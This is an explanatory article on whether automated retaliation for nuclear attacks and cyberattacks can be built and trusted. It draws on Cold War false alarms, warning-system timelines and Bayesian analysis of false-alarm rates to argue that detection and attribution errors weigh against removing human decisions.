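# Automated retaliation for nuclear attack and cyberattack: whether it can be built, and whether it can know that an attack happened and who made it

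## What an automated response has to decide

An automated response to an attack is one that a machine carries out, wholly or in part, without a new human decision. In nuclear strategy, the term covers systems that would launch missiles, or release the authority to launch them, when sensors indicate an attack. In computer security, it covers programs that cut off an intruder and, in a few proposals, programs that break into the intruder's machines. States became interested in the idea during the Cold War because a missile attack might leave leaders only minutes to respond, or kill them before they could. The Soviet Union built one such system, Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker once a nuclear strike had cut off the leadership. The main worry is that a machine might retaliate when nobody has attacked, or against the wrong party, because sensors give false alarms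 and attackers can hide their identity.

A false alarm in 1979 shows what such a machine would have to work out. At four in the morning on 3 October, Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, took a call from the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's command post. One of three radars on the West Coast had picked up, "with high confidence", a missile from a submarine, on course to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom described the call to his superior the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Four or five minutes remained, and he wondered how to use them. Strictly, the duty officer should then have brought in the national security adviser, the secretary of defense and the country's top general. The officer considered doing so but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted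 time of impact was passing. In *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified records, traces the alarm to a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, which had registered an incoming space object as a missile.

Odom added that a few weeks earlier, another radar system had also reported a track with high confidence, and that too was an object falling out of orbit. He could have put the president on the line instantly, so faster communications would not have helped. The data would have been too uncertain for the president to make a confident decision.

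### The three judgements in a reply

Any reply to an attack requires three judgements: that an attack has happened, that a particular party made it, and that the reply is appropriate. In a plain case, such as a declared enemy's bombers over a city, all three can be made at once. In other cases, it may be possible to make one judgement but not the others.

On the Oregon night there was no missile, but even a real missile launch is not necessarily an attack. On 14 March 1980 US sensors correctly detected the launch of two missiles from a site in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. Such launches were not unusual, Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, but the range of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs missile warning, convened a conference. It ended five minutes later,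 once the operators had worked out that both missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Early warning, the detection of missiles in flight, had worked. Attack assessment, the judgement of whether an attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading, took five minutes more. A machine that retaliated on detection alone could have started a war over a harmless launch.

Attribution means judging who made an attack. Neither of Odom's memos mentions it, presumably because there was then only one plausible enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, count nine nuclear-armed countries today, and a radar track that begins in the open sea does not show whose submarine fired. In a cyberattack, even the origin is hard to establish, because intruders commonly work through other people's computers.

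A state could correctly detect an attack and identify the attacker, yet still send a pointless reply. The US war plan had recently gained an option to fire land-based missiles while Soviet missiles were still in the air. In a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) published, Odom objected that the warning systems were not good enough, and that the chosen targets made little sense even if the warning were true. The American warheads would strike "empty Soviet silos", and their explosions could wreck the US missiles arriving in any second wave.

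Machines are already very good at carrying out a response once these judgements have been made. According to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green's *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the United States could reportedly switch its entire missile force from peacetime aim points in the ocean to wartime targets in 10 seconds. That speed does not help determine whether the targets deserve to be struck. On 9 November 1979, test software that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The forces reacted promptly and correctly to what the screens showed.

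Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine is right that an attack has happened in 99 of 100 warnings, and names the right attacker in 90% of those. It gets both right about 89 times in 100. Flawless launch equipment would not raise that figure, and faster equipment might lower it if the designers gain the speed by not waiting for a second radar to confirm the warning.

### Deterrence and second strike

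Retaliation is harm done in answer to an attack. Deterrence is the attempt to prevent the attack by making the other side expect retaliation that would cost it more than it could gain. In the simplest model an attacker stands to gain G, would suffer a cost C from retaliation, and puts the probability of suffering it at p. Attacking does not pay if

p × C > G.

Nuclear weapons make C enormous, so even a modest p may be enough. Most of the dispute about automation is a dispute about p.

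An attacker can try to lower p by destroying the victim's weapons in the first strike, or by killing the leaders and cutting the communications that would carry an order to retaliate (decapitation). A country has second-strike capability if its forces and communications could survive a first attack and answer it. When both sides have this capability, and both know it, the result is mutually assured destruction. Horowitz and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling's condition for a stable balance, that neither side's first strike can destroy the other's ability to strike back. From this they predict that countries that trust their second strike have little reason to take risks with automation, while countries that fear losing it have much more.

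### How much time there is

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. According to the National Security Archive, American satellites of the 1960s and 1970s gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning by detecting the heat of the rocket plume, and large ground radars gave about 15. For a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, the warning was three to seven minutes.

Only part of the warning time is available for making a decision, because launching the missiles also takes time. A 1975 Project RAND report estimated that the Minuteman, the main US land-based missile, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. To get the missiles away before warheads hit them, the US would have roughly 18 to 23 minutes after a satellite warning to assess the attack, find the president, decide and pass on the order. With radar warning alone, it would have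 about eight minutes. A submarine missile that arrives in three to seven minutes would leave no time for these steps. An attack would also endanger the command posts, and a committee print of the U.S. Congress stressed how short the period was between detecting an attack and losing much of the command system.

Officials disagreed about whether this was enough time. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured a senator that fifteen minutes was enough to make the assessment, hold an emergency conference with the president and give the order to fire. According to a critique from inside the Carter administration, a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

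Cyberattacks have no typical length. Malicious code can do its work on a computer within milliseconds, while an intruder stealing documents may stay in a network for months before anyone notices. Attacks that take milliseconds leave no time for a person to step in, which is a good reason to automate blocking. It is a much weaker reason to automate retaliation, because the victim usually loses little by retaliating a day later.

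### A scale of automation

Military writers often ask whether a human is "in the loop", meaning the system needs a person's positive input before it acts, or "on the loop", meaning a person supervises and can step in. Horowitz and colleagues use both terms and reserve "full autonomy" for systems that run unsupervised for a period of time. A five-step scale separates the cases a little more finely.

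| Step | Nuclear example | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| The machine alerts | Early-warning software identifies a launch and passes it to human operators | A monitoring program flags known malicious code |
| The machine recommends | VRYAN, a Soviet program meant to tell leaders when they had to strike first | A program proposes cutting off a server and waits for an analyst to approve |
| The machine acts unless stopped | No publicly known system; launch codes would go out after a countdown unless a commander cancelled it | A program disconnects a suspect laptop after one minute unless an analyst objects |
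| The machine acts once armed | Perimeter, which the leadership would switch on in a crisis | An agency switches on automatic blocking for the week of an election |
| The machine acts always | The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove* | A firewall drops forbidden traffic day and night |

The scale measures how little a person has to do, which varies separately from how much harm the machine can do. A firewall is on the last step, and its automation is uncontroversial. Perimeter is one step lower, since it handed over authority by itself but left human officers to launch. MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency program revealed in 2014, was to block attacks with no human involved and might later have struck back the same way. Striking back is a far larger act than anything a firewall does, but it would be on the same step.

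Publicly known nuclear practice is near the top of the table. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that early-warning systems use fixed rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then send the result to people for validation. They also quote the 2025 policy of US Strategic Command, in which the command promises a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorizing a launch.

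How far AI has entered these systems depends partly on what counts as AI. In September 2025, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Mishra and Reiner, writing the same month, described AI as part of nuclear operations for decades, because they count older rule-based programs. Newer AI has since moved closer to command systems, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, describes integration as under way and the safeguards as lagging. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, expects the United States to improve how computers process, verify and present warning information, which belongs to the first two steps. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve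 AI warfare’s risks*, observes that nearly everyone agrees on keeping a human in the loop, but doubts that this is enough protection.

### Launch on warning, predelegation, fail-deadly design and full automation

People often use these four terms as if they meant the same thing. They differ in who decides, and on what evidence.

Launch on warning means firing in response to early warning, before any enemy weapon has exploded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way. It is fast, but a human still decides. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Successive administrations have kept the option without committing to use it. A Reagan directive stated that the country did not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain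 about what it would do.

Under predelegation, a leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. A human still makes the decision, but it is a subordinate who probably has less information than the leader and may be under bombardment. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of the US alert posture, American commanders with this authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for massive destruction.

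A fail-deadly weapons system is designed so that losing contact with command leads to retaliation. Most dangerous equipment is instead designed to fail safe, like a lift whose brakes clamp when the cable snaps. A fail-deadly system does not need a computer; it could be a standing order telling a submarine captain to fire if communications from home stop.

In a fully automated system, the sensor triggers the weapon without any human decision. Such a system could still be fail-safe, switching itself off whenever it lost contact with headquarters. Real systems mix these features. Perimeter combined a fail-deadly trigger with a form of predelegation but was not fully automated.

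### The argument against automation

The case against letting machines retaliate has five premises.

1. Detection errs. Sensors, and the computers that process their data, sometimes report an attack when there is none, and may miss a real one. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that some other malfunction might one day produce another.
2. Attribution errs. Evidence about who made an attack can be missing or ambiguous, and an enemy can plant it.
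3. Nobody can drive these errors low enough, or measure how low they are. Horowitz and colleagues point out that there are no actual data on which signs reliably precede a surprise nuclear attack.
4. A mistaken reply is very costly. US planners worried in the missile age's first years that a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back once the warning proves false.
5. Other means can secure retaliation, so a state can deter attacks without running the risk.

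If all five premises hold, states should not automate retaliation. The first two are hard to deny, but they prove little on their own because people make the same mistakes. The strength of premise 4 depends heavily on the type of response. Blocking a harmless connection is a minor inconvenience, disabling an innocent hospital's server could kill patients, and a mistaken nuclear launch would probably start a nuclear war. The argument can therefore rule out automated missiles without ruling out automated firewalls.

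Defenders of automation have most reason to dispute premise 5. McNamara evidently believed it. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if it took 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend stronger second-strike forces. James Winnefeld, a retired US admiral, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019, argued that time pressure could lead a president to miss a real attack or answer a false one. He proposed making a delayed response possible, an option he called "decide under attack".

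All of this assumes that orders can still get through after the first explosions. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) thought launch on warning infeasible and unsafe, but also wrote that second-strike retaliation "leans precariously on a vulnerable command system". If he was right, the United States would still have to build what premise 5 describes. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American advocates of automation, conclude that the country needs its own dead hand.

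Suppose premise 5 is false and automation deters some attacks that nothing else would. It lowers the yearly chance of an enemy attack by d and adds a yearly chance e of a mistaken launch. Either event would probably mean nuclear war, so the harms are roughly equal and automation is worth having only if d is larger than e. Nobody has measured d, but an estimate of e could start from the record of false alarms. US warning systems produced at least five false alarms of missile attack between October 1979 and June 1980.

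## Detecting missiles before they land

Early warning of a missile attack relies on satellites and radar. While a missile's motor burns, its exhaust gives off intense infrared radiation that satellites can detect from orbit. After the motor burns out, the missile and its warheads coast through space as cold, solid objects that reflect radar waves. Satellites therefore provide the first warning, and radars later measure the path more precisely.

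*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked. When a satellite detected a hot spot, computers compared it with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Within minutes, coastal radars would detect any missile from a submarine. The large northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. NORAD's computers combined the reports and sent an analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to a backup command post in Maryland. These three command posts also received data directly from the satellites and the newest coastal radars. For submarine missiles, their duty officers could compare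 two displays, one fed by the sensors and one fed by NORAD.

If the data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at the four posts conferred by telephone. At the lowest level, the missile display conference, duty officers judged the raw data. A threat assessment conference brought in people as senior as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference.

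Radar detects a missile later than satellites do because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth's surface curves away beneath them. An object 1,000 kilometres up rises above the horizon only when it is about 3,400 kilometres from the radar. A missile that flies 10,000 kilometres in half an hour covers about 330 kilometres a minute, so it crosses that distance in roughly ten minutes. Building the radar well forward of the likely targets adds a few minutes of warning.

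### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

A satellite must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so it also detects other hot things. Hart and Goldwater mention atmospheric and ground phenomena that resemble a missile motor in infrared. Radars have different causes of false alarms, such as falling space debris. Sunlight on clouds may trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, as it did on a Soviet satellite in 1983, but it does not produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path. If both kinds of sensor report the same missile, a natural cause is much less likely than if two satellites do. Engineers use the term "dual phenomenology" for the requirement that both kinds detect the missile.

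The requirement delays confirmation of an attack until the slower sensor's data arrive. It also protects only against errors in the sensors themselves. After a computer merges the two streams of data, a fault later in the system can produce false data that appear to come from both sensors.

### The Soviet timetable

The Soviet Union followed the same rule, and one of its generals later put times to it. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, had been responsible for their control systems. He described the timetable in December 1992 to an American interviewer, and Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, published a summary written from notes. Satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had established the trajectory, about 14 minutes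 before the first warhead landed. The order then took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. Korobushin thought this left enough time even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. With exactly ten minutes for the decision, his figures give this sequence:

| Time before first impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 min | Satellites detect the launch |
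| 14 min | Radars confirm the trajectory |
| 4 min | The leaders decide |
| 3 min 47 s | The order reaches the launch sites |
| 2 min 47 s | The missiles leave their silos |

The equipment takes 73 seconds to carry out the decision, compared with 16 minutes of waiting for the radars and ten minutes for the leaders to decide. Faster transmission would therefore save almost no time. A much quicker reply would require dropping the radar confirmation or the human decision, both of which are checks against a false alarm.

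Korobushin called the planned reply a "retaliatory-meeting strike", the Soviet term for launch on warning. One early Soviet missile took 20 minutes to prepare, longer than the warning time radar provided, so it could not have been launched on warning. The Soviet Union had no suitable missiles until the mid-1970s.

In a later Russian account, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) puts the satellites' lead over radar at only about a minute. For a missile launched from the American Midwest, that is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's 16 minutes or with the radar horizon. It might be right for a submarine missile fired close to a Russian radar.

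### Errors at the sensor

In October 1960 a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system reported a missile attack. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. The echo from a warhead 3,000 kilometres away takes a fiftieth of a second, while one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, and if its computer matches the late echo to a recent pulse, the Moon appears to be close.

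A machine built to launch on that radar's report would have attacked the Soviet Union because the radar had mistaken the Moon for missiles. The United States had no operational network of infrared satellites to check the radar against. According to the National Security Archive, people quickly understood that the report was false.

The Oregon alarm of October 1979 was probably also a sensor error, but its cause was less clear at the time than the standard explanation suggests. Two days later, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that the cause was still undetermined. Further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less likely, and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a falling rocket body. The duty officer waited for a second report, but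 a machine that acted on that one radar's report would have retaliated for a missile that did not exist.

### Errors after the sensors

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was much harder to dismiss at first sight. Screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

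Declassified records show that a simulated attack from a test of NORAD's new computers passed into the live display, but investigators could not explain how. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they could not reproduce the exact failure, and he was unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives the simpler, popular version, in which a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer.

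NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing but had been refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. This was a sensible repair because it would keep test data away from the live system whatever the original fault had been, though it did not explain that fault.

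A machine wired to NORAD's combined display would very likely have launched. Checking whether the attack looked plausible would not have helped, because the simulation was meant to resemble a real one. A machine that read the satellites and radars directly would have had no reason to launch. Wright reports that the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were detecting no missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false alarm very probable almost from the start.

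The false alarms of 1980 began in a device that sent messages rather than analysing attacks. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

An alarm on 28 May preceded the two that accounts of the episode usually give, on 3 and 6 June. Defense Secretary Brown described the May alarm to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and at nearly the same time the Maryland post showed 9,000. The numbers vanished so quickly that nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

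On 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer there called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading.

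According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts had different numbers. NORAD's own screens never displayed the false missiles because its data arrived by another route, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

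A machine's response on 3 June would have depended on where it got its data. If it had read SAC's display of NORAD's messages, it would have launched against 200 missiles that did not exist. If it had read the sensors or NORAD's own screens, it would have done nothing. The officers' three tests are fairly easy to write as computer rules, and software could apply them faster than a duty crew at half past two in the morning, which favours automation. But someone has to think of the right rules beforehand, and that can be hard even for a known error. After 3 June, engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. When false missiles appeared again on 6 June, while NORAD was running its equipment in the old configuration to reproduce the fault, the program did not identify the error straight away.

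SAC started its bombers' engines a second time. Its duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of a missile attack, so in practice the response was already close to automatic, even though a person carried it out. The rule led to two unnecessary alerts in four days, which did little harm because crews can switch engines off again. Officials later told the duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions.

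The second June alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, as the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) noted that day. The GAO wrongly lists such a conference for 6 June.

A faulty 46-cent chip probably did cause the false warnings, but the explanation doesn't account for all the missile counts. Random twos in place of zeros could produce a count of 2,020, but they alone could not produce the 9,000 of 28 May or the six on the Pentagon's display on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, though the engineers who examined the parts still concluded that the chip was to blame.

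There is also some doubt about which alarm woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, a former member of Brzezinski's staff, wrote that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated this to 9 November 1979. Brzezinski gave 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. The night of 3 June 1980 fits the hour better. Odom was listening to the conference that night, and 2,200 looks like a number that the faulty chip could have produced. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November, so the story may combine two alarms.

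Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war, since trained people had to judge the data at every step. Bartholomew (1980), a State Department official, made a similar point to the secretary of state in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, writing that the computer had only a "burglar alarm function" and no direct role in decisions to retaliate. But the GAO testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had continued after the repairs. These judgements are compatible, because bombers with running engines are still a long way from a nuclear launch. Human decisions stood between the two, and an automated response would remove some of them.

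One side's alert can also look like a sign of attack to the other. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked a US defense official whether Soviet officers might react to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. The official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If both sides automated retaliation, each system could detect the other's precautions and count them as evidence of an attack.

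### Real rockets that were not attacks

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected the rocket correctly, but its early path resembled that of a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. A single such missile could have started a larger attack by blinding Russia's radars with a high-altitude explosion. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

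The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russia has three of these briefcases, for the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. Ryabikhin writes that permission to use nuclear weapons requires a code from at least two of them. People still dispute how seriously Russia's leaders took the alarm. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

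Nothing had malfunctioned, so a machine would have had no fault to detect. A system set to retaliate against any apparent missile on a threatening path might have launched before the path became clear. If it were set to ignore single missiles, it would have waited, but it would also have ignored the blinding shot that the Russians feared. The same ambiguity arose with the Soviet launches from the Kurile Islands in 1980. In both cases the missing information was the purpose of the launch, which infrared sensors and radar can't measure. Advance notice can supply that information if it reaches the people or software judging the track.

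Thresholds on the number of missiles have a similar weakness. A threshold of ten would have screened out the Norwegian rocket and the Oregon alarm, but not the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. A rule that the sensors themselves must agree would have done better in those two cases.

### Warning systems today

The United States still combines infrared satellites with radars. Its Space-Based Infrared System has replaced its Cold War satellites, and the large radars are in California, Massachusetts, Alaska, Greenland and England. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a wider command network of perhaps more than 200 separate systems, much of it left over from the Cold War. They expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support. In warning, it would combine data from many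 sensors to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster.

This could help with the kind of error that occurred in 1960, because software can compare far more signals than a duty officer can. It would help less with faults introduced after the sensor data have been combined, as happened in 1979 and 1980. In those alarms, officers had separate access to the sensors and could see that they showed no missiles. If the combined picture replaced that access, officers would lose the check that exposed those alarms as false.

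Russia's warning system had decayed badly by the end of 2014. Ryabikhin cites a newspaper report that only three old warning satellites remained, one of them faulty and the other two giving a few hours of coverage a day. For much of the day, then, Russia had no satellite to check its radars against. It launched six new warning satellites between 2015 and 2022, and has also built a new generation of Voronezh radars around its borders. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged one of these radars at Armavir, in southern Russia.

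Russian designers have also automated more of the judgement. According to Ryabikhin, they planned a visual channel for an operator to evaluate what the satellites detected, but later removed it. They reasoned that experts write and test the algorithm, while an operator has less training and may be upset. The system now moves between threat levels automatically, though an operator can report the warning separately and argue that it is an error. Ryabikhin accepts that no algorithm can cover every natural event or provocation, and thinks the process cannot work without people.

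China is building a warning system with less old equipment to work around. It has put infrared warning satellites into high orbit and built large radars, and in 2019 President Vladimir Putin said Russia was helping. Saltini and colleagues think China's simpler command network makes it easier to install new technology quickly.

### Who plans to launch on warning

The United States keeps its option to launch on warning mainly because a surprise attack could destroy its land-based missiles in their silos. Wright calculated in 2015 that if Russia destroyed all 450 of those missiles, the United States would still have about 1,050 of its roughly 1,500 missile warheads, all on submarines. That many would probably deter Russia as well as 1,500 would. American officials replied that a president should have every option, and that taking missiles off alert might start a race to restore the alert in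 a crisis. Wright answered that nobody would need to restore it if war plans no longer included launching on warning. This seems right as long as orders can still reach the submarines after an attack, which Blair doubted.

There was also pressure to move away from the option after the false alarms. In his June 1980 memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged programs that would let the country survive a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", rather than having to decide in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

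Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, permits launch on warning but does not require it. Under the doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched at it or its allies. Ryabikhin argues against a massive reply even if a warhead has already landed, because the launch could have been an accident, an act of terrorism or part of an exercise.

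China long planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The US Defense Department now reports that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China's large new silo fields give it a reason to, since fixed silos are easier to target than mobile launchers. Britain and France have no land-based nuclear missiles that they would have to launch quickly to avoid losing, and India's stated policy is to retaliate after an attack. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law goes further than launch on warning by allowing a nuclear strike if the leadership judges that an attack is imminent.

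## How likely a warning is to be wrong

The NORAD officers who suspected a false alarm in November 1979 had good reason to, even before they contacted the radar sites, because there had been false alarms before but never a Soviet attack. When real attacks are much rarer than false alarms, most alarms are false, even if the sensor is very accurate.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how strong this effect is. It combines three numbers: the base rate (how often real attacks occur, before any sensor has reported), the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and how often it gives an alarm when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real equals the frequency of real alarms divided by the frequency of all alarms. In symbols, where the bar means "given":

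P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

This example uses invented numbers. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods. In each period, the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10 million, or about one attack in 190 years. A sensor detects 99% of attacks. When there is no attack, it gives a false alarm in 1 period out of 100,000, or about once every two years. Over 10 billion periods, there would be about 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect about 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its roughly 101,000 alarms would be real.

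Even if the sensor caught every attack, an alarm would still be only about 1% likely to be real. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that to 9%. People who hear that the sensor catches 99% of attacks often guess that an alarm is 99% likely to be real. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, ignores how rare attacks are.

The answer also depends on what counts as an alarm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in early-warning systems, nearly three a week. If there were three alarms a week and the other numbers stayed the same, the chance that a given alarm was a real attack would be about 1 in 30,000.

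### When two sensors agree

Suppose the system has a second, equally good sensor and responds only when both give an alarm. If the two are fully independent, both will give a false alarm in the same period only once in 10 billion periods, and both will detect a real attack 98% of the time. An alarm from both is then 99.9% likely to be real.

Full independence is a strong assumption. It means that whatever causes a false alarm in one sensor never makes a false alarm in the other more likely. If a small share of false alarms strike both sensors at once, the result changes a great deal:

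| Share of false alarms that strike both sensors | Chance that an alarm from both is real | How often both are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 99.9% | Once in 190,000 years |
| 1% | 49% | Once in 190 years |
| 10% | 9% | Once in 19 years |

These shared causes matter more than the accuracy of each sensor. If engineers eliminated every false alarm that affected only one sensor but left the 1% that affected both, an alarm from both would still be only 49% likely to be real. If each sensor caught 90% of attacks instead of 99%, that likelihood would fall only to 45%. A third sensor would not help if the same faults affected it.

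Reliability engineers call such faults common-cause failures. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, reports that they typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure rate below the rate of common-cause failures. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared power, control or location.

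A tenth is probably too high for the sensors themselves, because satellites and radars already use different technologies, but it may be far too low for the computers that combine their data. Faults outside the sensors, like those of November 1979 and June 1980, can make any number of sensors seem to agree. An enemy could also cause a shared error deliberately. Blair warned that hackers who got into the warning network could corrupt the data a president would use to decide.

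Requiring agreement also means missing a few more attacks. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) analyses this trade-off for an alliance whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and the same mathematics applies to sensors. If there are n voters, each votes yes with probability p during a real attack, and retaliation needs at least τ votes, then the probability of retaliation is

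R = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = τ to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Replacing p with the probability of a yes vote when there is no attack gives F, the probability of accidental retaliation. A higher τ lowers both R and F. With three of the sensors in the example and a requirement that any two agree, R is 99.97% and F is about 3 in 10 billion. That looks excellent, but this formula assumes that the voters err independently.

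### The effect of a crisis

Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack in any ten minutes to 1 in 10,000. A single alarm is then about 91% likely to be real, up from 1%, even though the sensor has not improved and its data could be exactly the same.

This is sound as probability. A doctor rightly takes a positive test more seriously in a patient with symptoms, and a warning officer who ignored a crisis would be throwing away information. But the base rate is hard to choose. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* defines probability as a degree of belief, and the base rate almost has to be one, because there is no series of nuclear attacks to count. A chance of 1 in 10,000 every ten minutes adds up to about 17% over thirteen days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis. Nobody could tell during the crisis whether that number was right or whether the true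 chance was 1 in a million every ten minutes, in which case the same alarm would be only 9% likely to be real.

A crisis may also make false alarms more common. NORAD feared sabotage enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, according to a book by Blair cited in *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). RAND describes a scenario in which a Russian satellite reports a flare, then is hit by orbital debris and falls silent. In calm times its operators might suspect an accident, but in a crisis they would have to consider that the Americans had destroyed it. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% in the example would fall to 50%.

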